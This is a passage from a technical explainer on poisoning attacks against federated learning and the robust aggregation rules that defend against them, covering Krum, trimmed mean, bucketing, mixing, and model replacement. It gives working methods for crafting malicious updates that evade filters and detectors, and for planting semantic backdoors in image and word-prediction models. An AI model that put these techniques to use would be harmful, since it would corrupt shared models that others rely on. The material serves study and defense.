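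where w_before is the next global model without the attack and w_after is the one with it. This pushes each parameter as far as possible against its natural direction. Pushing it far in either direction also worked against Krum, but did much less harm to the median and trimmed mean.

Against Krum, one malicious client sends −λ·s, and the attackers look for a large λ at which Krum still selects this update. They compute an upper limit for λ from the distances between updates, then halve it until a trial run of Krum picks their update. The other malicious clients send near-copies to give the first client's update close neighbors. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that update needs only 59 honest neighbors instead of 78. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates run the trial on the updates they would have sent honestly, adding copies of the malicious update until Krum picks it.

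The attack on the trimmed mean is simpler, and it works even though the rule discards every malicious value. In the earlier seven-client example, the honest updates are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the parameter should rise. Both attackers send 0.6. The rule removes the two lowest values, which are theirs, and the two highest, which are honest. The remaining three average 0.87, while the five honest updates average 1.02. Sending −50 would have the same effect but would be easier to notice. Attackers who cannot see the honest values can instead send values three or four standard deviations from their own average. The same updates work against the median.

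Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and gave the server the correct number of attackers. Their error rates for neural networks on handwritten digits and on microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue include both levels of knowledge:

| Images and rule | No attack | Own updates only | All updates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
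| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue, Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue, median | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Random updates with the same average and spread as honest ones barely changed the error on digits, so most of the damage comes from how the malicious updates are designed. Knowing the honest updates helped the attacker surprisingly little, except against the trimmed mean on digits. The fourth rule, Bulyan, begins by running Krum, and Fang and colleagues attacked it with the updates they had made for Krum.

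These results are consistent with the error bounds for the median and trimmed mean, which describe how error shrinks as clients and data increase but leave out constant factors that can determine whether a model is usable. Fang and colleagues also tried a defense in which the server measures how each update changes the loss on validation examples it holds, then drops the updates that increase the loss most. This defense stopped the attack on the trimmed mean in some cases but did little against the one on Krum.

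### Attacks for an unknown rule, and a spectral filter

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can use the fact that most rules reject updates that lie unusually far from the rest. Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr built two attacks on this in 2021. In both, the malicious update is

Δ_mal = G + γ·p

where p is a harmful direction, such as the opposite of G or the negative of the standard deviations. The attackers look for the largest γ that satisfies a limit on distance. For Min-Max the limit is

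max over i of ‖Δ_mal − Δ_i‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖

so the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the total instead:

Σ_i ‖Δ_mal − Δ_i‖² ≤ max over i of Σ_j ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

Here i and j run over the honest clients, or over the attackers' own honestly trained updates if they cannot see any others. If the noise is equal in every coordinate, both limits allow a shift of length about √d·σ, which is one standard deviation per coordinate (z = 1) when spread evenly. The advantage over a fixed z is that the attackers recalculate the shift each round as the spread of honest updates changes.

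Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested Min-Max and Min-Sum with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones created by the attacker, who could see all the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, Min-Max raised the error from about 35 percent to 45 percent under Multi-Krum, 49 percent under the trimmed mean and 55 percent under the median. Min-Sum raised it to 41, 49 and 46 percent under the same rules. The damage was small on handwritten digits, where Min-Max raised Multi-Krum's error from 2 percent to 6 percent.

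Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defense, DnC (divide-and-conquer), which looks for the direction that malicious updates share. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, subtracts the average update from each update, and finds the direction along which the results are largest overall (the top singular vector). It scores each update by its squared component along that direction and discards the updates with the highest scores. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates it never discarded.

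Coordination helps attackers against Krum, but it makes them detectable here. Suppose the server samples 10,000 coordinates and the attackers shift each by one standard deviation, σ. Their distances to honest updates look ordinary because the noise in honest updates is about as large as the shift. But that noise points in a different direction for each client, while the attackers all shift in the same direction. Along that direction, honest updates vary by about σ, and the malicious ones lie √10,000σ = 100σ from the honest average.

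This works if the attackers' shift is the largest pattern in the updates. Updates from honest clients with unusual data can also share a direction, and the server may then discard those instead. The server also has to assume a value for f to know how many updates to remove.

### Less noise to hide in

Another reply is to make honest updates more alike, which leaves the attacker less room. With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

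m_i(t) = β·m_i(t − 1) + (1 − β)·g_i(t)

where t is the round and β is a number below 1. Independent noise from different rounds partly cancels. If the true gradient changes slowly, the noise in m_i settles at √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times the noise in one gradient, or about 23 percent for β = 0.9 and 7 percent for β = 0.99. A shift of one standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The clients have to do the averaging themselves. If the server applied momentum after combining the gradients, the rule would still face the full spread in every round.

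In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) turned this into a convergence proof. They require the rule's error to be at most a constant times the largest distance between two honest inputs. The trimmed mean, both medians and a variant of Krum meet this condition for any f below n/2. Because honest momentums move closer together during training, the permitted error shrinks too. The proof assumes a smooth loss and unbiased gradients with bounded variance, but not Krum's condition that the gradient be longer than the noise. Momentum lags behind the true gradient, however, because it includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. In their experiments with four attacks, robust rules and momentum worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some of the attacks.

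Centered clipping, from 2021, also uses the past. The server starts from the previous round's combined momentum v and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ_i min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖) · (m_i − v)

The server uses a client's update in full if it is within distance τ of v, and otherwise shortens its difference from v to length τ. One client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. If τ = 1 and 5 of 25 clients are malicious, they can together move it by at most 0.2. Unlike Krum, the rule doesn't discard any client or need a value for f. But Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that choosing τ requires knowing the variance of the gradients in advance, and that the original guarantee covers only a malicious share below 1/9.7, or about 10 percent.

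The experiments by Özfatura and colleagues are less encouraging. All their clients used momentum, yet small shifts still halved accuracy under Multi-Krum, as the table above shows. The attackers measured their shift in standard deviations of the momentums, so it shrank along with the noise but didn't disappear. With centered clipping at τ = 1, accuracy was 82 percent for z = 0.25, 66 percent for 0.5, and 50 percent for 1 and 1.5. Clipping shortened the larger shifts without changing their direction. At z = 1.5, the clipped disturbances in consecutive rounds were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they added up.

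Özfatura and colleagues then designed an attack that combines this accumulation with a larger shift in a few sensitive parameters. They found these parameters with a network-pruning method, which identifies a network's most important connections. Shifting only a few parameters by 1.5 standard deviations adds little to the total distance, so the update still looks ordinary. The attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 15.5 percent against some robust rules, even though clients had similar data.

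### Keeping one direction for many rounds

Attacks that start afresh in every round can lose much of their effect because their changes in different rounds partly cancel out. If an attack moves a parameter by the same amount in each of 100 rounds, the parameter moves 100 steps when the direction stays the same, but typically only about 10 when the direction is random each time. Xie, Fang and Gong tracked Fang's attack on the trimmed mean while a model trained on handwritten digits. For nearly 1,000 rounds, about 10 percent of the malicious update's coordinates changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Over the last 1,500 or so rounds, the share rose above 40 percent and the model recovered.

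In the PoisonedFL attack, the attackers choose a random list s of d signs at the start and never change it. Every fake client sends an update with those signs in every round. The direction has nothing to do with the task, but a neural network stops working if its parameters move far enough in almost any random direction. The attackers therefore need only the global models that the server sends them, and don't need training data, honest updates or knowledge of the rule.

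The attackers use these models to choose the size of their update. The change in the global model over the last round combines honest and malicious contributions. The attackers subtract an estimate of their own part to find roughly which parameters honest clients are changing most, and they make their update large in the same parameters. The update's total length is a multiple c of the last global change, and c starts at 8.

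To check whether the server is filtering out their updates, the attackers compare the signs of the global model's movement over the past 50 rounds with s. If their updates had no effect, about half the signs would match by chance. With a million parameters, more than about 501,200 matches would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so even a slight excess indicates that the attack is working. If there is no such excess, they multiply c by 0.7, but never let it fall below 0.5.

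With 240 fake clients beside 1,200 genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised the error on CIFAR-10 under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean from about 35 percent to 90 percent, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes. On digit classification, it raised Multi-Krum's error from 2 to 75 percent, while none of the seven other attacks tested raised it above 7 percent.

The attack from *A Little Is Enough* had almost no effect in the same tests. Under the trimmed mean, the CIFAR-10 error rose from 34.7 to 35.2 percent. The small share of attackers may be part of the reason. For a typical round of 120 genuine clients and 24 fake ones, the formula gives a z of only about 0.23.

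A server can look for fixed signs, since an honest client's signs change as training proceeds. Xie, Fang and Gong built a detector that does this, then evaded it by flipping a small part of s at random in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly. Such a detector also requires the server to recognize the same client in different rounds, which a system for anonymous phones may not allow.

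### Attackers who do not communicate

Most of these attacks require malicious clients to share their updates or take instructions from one place. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that requirement. It describes hypothetical malware that infects phones, detects when a phone is taking part in federated learning and alters its update using only information on that device. The infected phones run the same program without exchanging any information while it runs.

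Each one trains honestly to obtain its local model w_i, then sends

w_i − μ · w_i/‖w_i‖

The formula shrinks the trained model toward zero by a distance μ. All the clients started the round from the same global model, so their trained models are nearly alike and so are the malicious directions. This gives the attackers much of the benefit of coordination without any messages. (Applied to the update Δ_i instead of the whole model, the same formula would resemble inner product manipulation.)

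The client cannot see how far apart the honest updates are, so it estimates μ from the global models it has received. For each parameter, it records the change between consecutive models, takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. μ is the length of the resulting vector. The reasoning is that past changes to the global model show how large a change the server's rule allows.

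With 20 percent of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points under Multi-Krum, 26 under the median and 51 under the trimmed mean. On digits, accuracy fell by only 12 to 15 points under these rules, but by about 80 under several newer filters. FLTrust, a defense in which the server computes a reference update on its own trusted data, kept the drop below 10 points on both datasets. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where such data exist, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20 percent of clients are malicious.

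PoisonedFL was far less effective in tests by Mouri and colleagues than in its own paper. Under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, whereas Xie, Fang and Gong had found that it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Mouri and colleagues trained for 255 rounds on CIFAR-10, while the PoisonedFL experiment on digits ran for more than 2,000. The shorter training may explain part of the gap, because the attack's effect accumulates over rounds, but the models and the distribution of data among clients also differed.

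XFED is difficult to carry out in phone networks because each infected device needs a history of global models to estimate μ, and a phone that takes part only once receives just one. XFED's clients by definition cannot pool the models they receive, as fake clients under a single attacker can. XFED's assumptions fit better where the same clients return every round, as hospitals or banks do, but an attacker would then have to break into several well-guarded institutions.

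## Why clients with different data make attacks harder to tell apart

The attacks in the previous section keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. Part of that spread is sampling noise, which momentum reduces. The rest comes from heterogeneous data, meaning that the data distribution varies between clients. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their updates will differ even when both train on all their records. Averaging over many rounds doesn't remove this difference, so the server can't tell whether a client whose updates differ from the others is malicious or just has unusual patients.

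### Two worlds with identical messages

Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter, w. Client i has the loss ½(w − a_i)², so a_i is the value that suits its data best. For 90 clients a_i is 0, and for the other ten it is 10. If everyone is honest, the average loss is lowest at w = 1. If the ten are malicious and invented their value, the honest clients' average loss is lowest at w = 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 1.

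Knowing that exactly ten clients were malicious would not help the server. The ten could be among those reporting 0, and then the best value for the 90 honest clients would be 100/90, or about 1.11. Any value the server chooses differs from at least one of 0 and 1.11 by about 0.56 or more.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version. Let δ = f/n be the malicious share, g_i(w) the gradient of honest client i, and g(w) the average over honest clients. The honest clients may differ by a limited amount, ζ²:

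average of ‖g_i(w) − g(w)‖² ≤ ζ², for every w

The proof puts the minority's best value at ζ/√δ and everyone else's at 0. The overall best value is then ζ√δ if the minority is honest and 0 if it is malicious. An answer halfway between them misses both by ζ√δ/2. With these losses, the gradient equals the distance from the best value, so in one of the two worlds the squared gradient at the final model is at least

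δζ²/4

In the example, δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 10, which gives 0.25, or 0.5². (The actual variation among the clients is 9, just inside the limit.)

The bound holds for any number of rounds and any amount of computing power, even if every client computes its gradient exactly. When all clients draw from one distribution, the error shrinks as each client collects more data, but here more data would only reduce the uncertainty in each group's answer. The argument depends on the server having no information except the clients' messages. A server with trustworthy data of its own might tell the two worlds apart.

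### Accuracy lost without an attacker

Most robust rules are designed to find an update that represents the majority, but when clients have different data, there may not be one. Suppose 51 clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The average is about 0.01, but Krum and both medians return 1, even though no client is malicious. Larger batches would bring the updates together if the spread came from noise, but they have no effect here because the spread comes from differences in the clients' data.

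Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, heterogeneous data and no attack:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum lost almost 40 points of accuracy because it applies only one client's update per round. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which average many clients' values, lost little or nothing. Protection therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, at least when the classes are about equally common.

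Rare classes make the problem worse. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recognizer on a dataset in which each digit was about half as common as the one before. They sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal block. About half the clients therefore held only the most common digit, while the five rarest digits fitted into a single client's block. With no attackers, averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, Krum 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4.

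These figures overstate how well the models performed, because the test images had the same imbalance. The two most common digits made up about 75 percent of them, and the three most common about 88 percent. A model can therefore score over 80 percent while recognizing only two or three of the ten digits, which is how Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the result.

### Copying an honest client

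In the mimic attack, every malicious client sends a copy of one honest client's update. The server cannot reject the copies for being unusual without also rejecting the original. The attackers could add a little noise to the copies, since exact duplicates might look suspicious.

Suppose ten honest clients send an update of 1, ten send −1, and five malicious clients copy one of the updates of 1. The honest average is 0, and the average of all 25 updates is only 0.2, but the median is 1. Krum also returns 1, because the copies give the updates of 1 more close neighbors.

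The attackers choose which client to copy by watching the honest updates during roughly the first pass through the data. They find the direction in which these updates vary most, then pick the client whose updates lie farthest along it. This requires access to other clients' updates. The attackers could instead copy any honest client they can observe, but the attack would be less effective.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on digit recognition with five malicious clients out of 25. Under attack, Krum reached 90.4 percent accuracy when all clients had similar data, but only 37.3 percent when each client had just one or two digits. Accuracy with plain averaging, which has no defense, barely changed, from 93.2 to 92.7 percent. Averaging did best because the attack exploits robust rules' preference for updates that look typical.

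### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median. The server shuffles the n updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages.

In the example with 51 clients at 1 and 50 at −1, buckets of two usually solve the problem. About half the buckets contain one client of each kind and average 0, while about a quarter average 1 and a quarter average −1. The median of these averages is then 0, close to the true average.

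Bucketing with s clients per bucket divides the variance between honest buckets by s, but a single malicious client can control its bucket's average. With five malicious clients out of 25, buckets of two give 13 averages, and the attackers control at most five. Buckets of three give only nine, so the attackers control a majority if they land in different buckets.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with a suitable bucket size s, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is on the order of δ times the variation among honest updates. This matches the two-worlds bound up to a constant. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median is d times larger, though they suspect this comes from how they measure the variation. The theorem allows s up to about 0.5/δ for the medians but only 0.25/δ for Krum. With 20 percent of clients malicious, the medians can use buckets of two, but Krum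 loses its guarantee with any bucketing.

The stricter limit for Krum comes from a gap that Karimireddy and colleagues found in the original analysis. Krum chooses a client after seeing the updates, so that client's expected distance from the others can be much larger than that of an honest client chosen in advance. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues avoids this problem but works only when fewer than a quarter of the buckets are malicious.

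The table gives their results with buckets of two, which they tried with Krum as well:

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

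(Training was much shorter in the mimic experiment, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable with each other.)

Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the geometric median, but Krum remained much less accurate. Centered clipping worked nearly as well without bucketing. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping for practical use, despite the weaknesses described in the previous section.

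Any improvement also depends on chance, because the shuffle may pair similar clients and leave every bucket in the example at 1 or −1. The guarantee covers only the average over shuffles.

### Nearest-neighbor mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) replaces the random groups with groups based on distance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n mixed updates.

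In the earlier seven-client example, the honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and both attackers send 50. The five updates nearest to any honest one, counting itself, are the five honest updates, so mixing replaces each of them with their average, 1.02. Each attacker's update is averaged with the other attacker's and the three nearest honest ones, and becomes 20.7. Krum and the median now both return 1.02, whereas without mixing Krum returned 0.9 and the median returned 1.1.

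Mixing is less useful against attackers who stay close to the honest updates. If both attackers send 0.6, mixing moves the median from 0.90 to 0.86, slightly farther from the right answer.

The general guarantee uses the robustness coefficient κ, which limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest updates. Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

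(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

The improvement is largest when there are few attackers. For a rule with κ = 6, the new limit is about 0.57 when one client out of 100 is malicious and about 6.2 when ten are. With ten, the guarantee is no better than without mixing, though the rule may still do better in practice. The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the right order without mixing, yet mixing improved its accuracy considerably in experiments, so these worst-case limits evidently don't capture the full benefit.

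Allouah and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits with four malicious clients out of 17. They divided the images very unevenly, so that most clients had few examples of most digits. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks, including mimic, label flipping and tuned versions of the attacks by Baruch and by Xie:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
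|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, while bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. Even the best result was 19 points below the 98 percent that averaging reached without attackers. These figures are also the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, and a real server without a clean test set could not easily identify that point.

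Mixing takes time proportional to n²·d, about the same as Krum. It also does not rule out the attack hidden in a single coordinate, which is a risk in models with many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* cuts each gradient into low-dimensional pieces to reduce that risk.

Neither bucketing nor mixing can overcome the two-worlds argument. If 90 clients send 0 and ten send 10, mixing leaves the 90 values at 0 and moves the other ten to 1.11, so the median is 0. With buckets of two, about 81 percent of the buckets contain only zeros, so the median is again 0. Both methods ignore the ten clients even if they are honest.

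### How many attackers are too many

The bound δζ²/4 assumes that the same ζ² limits the differences between clients for every model. This assumption can fail even in simple linear regression. Suppose one client's loss is ½w² and another's is constant. Their gradients are w and 0, with a variance of w²/4, which grows without limit as w moves away from 0.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variation grow with the honest clients' average gradient:

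average of ‖g_i(w) − g(w)‖² ≤ ζ² + B²·‖g(w)‖²

They proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

When B = 0, this is the usual limit of one half. It falls to one third for B² = 1, one quarter for B² = 2 and one tenth for B² = 8.

Many honest clients may provide almost no evidence about a parameter. Suppose that for 80 of 100 clients the loss hardly changes with w. Ten clients have steep losses centered on 0, another ten have equally steep losses centered on 1,000, and one of these two groups is malicious. The other 80 barely affect the honest optimum, so it is close to 1,000 if the first group is malicious and at 0 if the second is. The server cannot tell which, so its estimate is wrong by at least about 500 in one of the two cases, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the error without limit. The attackers make up half of the clients with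 relevant data, although they are only a tenth of all clients. Ten of the 90 honest clients supply nearly the whole gradient, which gives B² = 8 and a limit of exactly 10 percent malicious clients.

Below the limit, the final loss can still exceed the best possible loss by at least

(1/8μ) · f·ζ² / (n − (2 + B²)·f)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' average loss. The denominator shrinks to zero as the attackers approach the limit.

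A rule with robustness coefficient κ has a convergence guarantee if κB² is below 1. The smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), would give the limit above, but Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves it. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the guarantee for such a rule would hold for any B² below 8. Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 0.5, so the guarantee can cover it only when B² is below 2. Mixing reduces the error to the right order but tolerates fewer attackers than the limit allows.

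Experiments also show rules failing when well under half of the clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients that reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, all with mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A B² of 2 would explain this, though the rules might also have failed before reaching the theoretical limit. In a regression task where each of seven honest clients had one data point, training with mixing and the trimmed mean still succeeded against three attackers, 30 percent of the clients. The number of attackers a system can tolerate therefore depends on the task and on how unevenly the data are divided.

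If ζ is zero, the minimum error disappears. The honest clients' gradients are then all zero at the same model, so one model suits them all. A large neural network may come close to this, since it can often fit both the data of a client with only threes and that of a client with only sevens. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when ζ is zero, training can reach the optimum despite attackers, as long as δ is small compared with 1/B². They also found that B² fell as they made their network wider. But no network can fit two clients who give different labels to the same input. In content moderation, for example, honest users disagree about which words are abusive.

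### Learned weights

Bucketing and mixing still treat clients equally once the robust rule has accepted them. If the accepted clients have few examples of some class, the model will learn that class poorly. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, give each client a weight λ_i and choose the weights and the model together to minimize

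λ_1·L_1(w) + λ_2·L_2(w) + … + λ_n·L_n(w)

where L_i is client i's loss. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The server limits the size of any one weight and the number of clients that may have a weight above zero.

Each step takes two exchanges. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model. It sends this model to the clients, which return their losses and gradients on it. The server then shifts weight toward clients with low losses and toward those whose gradients helped reduce the weighted loss. It sets the smallest weights to zero and uses the new weights to update the actual model.

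Parsa and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than existing methods under five attacks, particularly when data were very heterogeneous and many clients were malicious. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 percent of the clients reversed their gradients. The method quickly reduced the weights of these clients, while the weights of honest clients settled at useful levels. They also found that it reached higher accuracy than the other methods for the same number of exchanges, so the second exchange may not slow training overall.

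The guarantee requires 2f + 2 ≤ n and assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, a limit the server can approximately enforce by clipping gradients. The error bound still grows with the differences between honest clients. The method also relies on losses that clients report, and an honest client whose data are hard to fit may get less weight because its loss is high. In the two-worlds example, a server that gives equal weight to 90 clients would minimize the weighted loss by choosing the 90 at 0, again excluding the other ten whether or not they were honest.

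### When poisoned data are enough

The malicious clients in the two-worlds example don't have to forge their updates, because unmodified software would send the same messages if their data favored the value 10. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose data can steer the global model to the same result as one who writes the gradients directly.

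They consider personalized federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model v_i and a penalty ρ·‖w − v_i‖² holds it close to the global model w. The client sends the gradient of this penalty. Suppose an attacker can bring the global model to a target w* by sending gradients that settle at some vector h. The penalty's gradient is 2ρ(w − v), so a client whose own model is

v = w* − h/(2ρ)

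would send exactly h once the global model reached w*. The attacker therefore invents examples and labels them according to v. With enough of them, ordinary training recovers v almost exactly, and the unmodified software does the rest.

The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and an attack that converges. It also requires that a client with enough consistent data learns the model that its data describe, a condition that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally don't meet this condition, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. The result can apply to a network's last layer if the earlier layers are fixed, but the attacker must then find inputs that produce the required values at that layer.

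These conditions help reconcile the theorem with the argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that poisoned data cannot produce arbitrary updates. The theorem is about the final model, so the poisoned client doesn't have to match the forged gradient in every round. It also doesn't cover most deep networks, where the two kinds of attack may differ greatly.

Because of the equivalence, limits on defenses against forged gradients also apply to poisoned data. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest difference between honest clients' preferred models. In the opening example, this is 10/90 × 10, or 1.11. An algorithm whose error limit is a multiple of that difference must be exactly right when all honest clients agree, so it must answer 0 in case the clients at 10 are malicious. If those clients are honest and ten of the clients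 at 0 are malicious instead, its error is 1.11.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also carried out the attack on a linear digit classifier. One attacker, against ten honest clients with 6,000 images each, tried to make the model read every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The attacker needed only 2,000 random images, generated close to the boundaries between classes, where a label reveals most about the model. The researchers' gradient attack failed when they replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, which limits any one client's influence.

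In larger systems, an attacker may need more poisoned examples than a client can process. For linear regression, one poisoned example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients, n, and its label in proportion to n², so a simple check for outliers could catch it. An attacker who keeps the inputs at an ordinary size needs on the order of n² examples. With 1,000 clients, that is about a million, ignoring constants, which may be more than a phone can process in a round.

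## Model replacement, in which one client overwrites the shared model

Averaging weakens the effect of poisoned data because a client's update counts for only 1/n of the result. A client that writes its own update can cancel this by scaling up the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that under plain averaging, a single client can overwrite the global model in one round with a model of its own, an attack they call model replacement.

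### Multiplying one update

Suppose client n has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the next global model. The server multiplies each update by η/n, so the client has to multiply its change, X − w, by n/η. To hit X exactly, it would also have to subtract the other updates, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, but it doesn't know them. Late in training, though, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, and they roughly cancel when added together. The attacker can therefore leave them out and send

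Δ_n = (n/η)·(X − w)

The next global model is then X plus η/n times the sum of the honest updates, which is close to X.

In an example with ten clients, η = 1 and a one-parameter model with w = 0.50, the attacker wants X = 0.80. The nine honest updates lie between −0.04 and 0.04 and add up to 0.01. The attacker multiplies its change of 0.30 by ten and sends 3. The average update is 0.301, so the new model is 0.801. If the attacker had sent 0.30, the new model would have been only 0.531.

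The attacker scales its update on the assumption that the honest updates roughly cancel. This approximation is worse early in training, when honest updates tend to agree. Suppose the shared model is a single number, 0.50, and the server adds the average of ten clients' updates to it. An attacker who wants to move the model to 0.80 sends an update of 3. If the nine honest updates were each 0.10, the new model would be 0.89. Two attackers in the same round can also overshoot. If both sent 3 and the honest updates canceled, the new model would be 1.10, so attackers in the same round divide the update between them.

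In the original paper, n is the whole population of clients, so its numbers need converting to the notation used here, where n is the number of clients in a round. The image experiment has a population of 100 and a step size of 1, which gives a factor of 100. Only ten clients take part in each round, so in the notation used here n = 10 and η = 0.1, and the factor is again 100. This η means that the server moved the model only a tenth of the way toward the average of the clients' models. In the word-prediction experiment, 100 of 83,293 clients take part in each round and the paper's step size is 800. That corresponds to an η of about 0.96 and a factor of about 104, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues round to 100.

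An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each time they take part and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model. The factor doesn't have to be exact. In the word-prediction experiment, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and much larger ones did not ruin the model.

### Training a model with a semantic backdoor

The replacement model has to do the ordinary task well, or the operator will notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore trained it on a mixture of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples. For CIFAR-10, 20 of the 64 images in each batch were cars with a chosen feature, mislabeled as birds. The features were green paint (30 images in the dataset), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12).

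A semantic backdoor's trigger can also be an object that only the attacker has, such as an unusual hat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attacker who can add a pixel pattern to images while the model is in use hardly needs a backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool an unpoisoned model too.

For word prediction, the attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word that should follow. One of the ten test sentences was "pasta from Astoria is delicious", in which the model was meant to predict "delicious". The attacker added the sentence to the end of ordinary text and trained only on the last word, which left the rest of the model's behavior nearly unchanged.

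### Constrain-and-scale

An update multiplied by 100 is easy to spot if the server looks at individual updates. (Secure aggregation would prevent it from looking.) Constrain-and-scale makes the model less conspicuous by training it to minimize

L = α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_ano

L_class is the error on the mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector, for instance by its distance from the current global model. With α close to 1, the attacker trains mainly for accuracy, while a smaller α makes the model look more normal but may weaken the backdoor. The attacker then multiplies the resulting change as before. This also multiplies the length of the update, so if that length is limited and the attacker needs a factor of 100, the distance between X and w can be at most a hundredth of the limit.

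If the detector checks only the length of an update, the attacker can use a simpler method called train-and-scale. It trains without the penalty and multiplies the change X − w by S/‖X − w‖, where S is the length of the longest update the server accepts. To find S, the attacker can have one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it, or train several honest models and measure their updates. Several malicious clients can also split the update between them. When five of the 100 clients in a round did this, each update looked ordinary and backdoor accuracy was still 50 percent.

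Testing each client's model for accuracy doesn't solve model replacement when clients' data are heterogeneous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of honest training, starting from an image model that was already 91 percent accurate. At least once, 28 of the 100 clients sent a model with 10 percent accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected such models would have excluded many honest clients.

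### One poisoned round

On both tasks, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100 percent immediately after one malicious client took part in one round, and accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Poisoned data without scaling did not introduce the backdoor in one round.

The image result comes from a narrow test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three photographs for each feature and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. They also removed images with the feature from the honest clients' data, so no other client was training the model to label a green car as a car. They report that the attack still works when honest clients have similar images, but the backdoor fades sooner.

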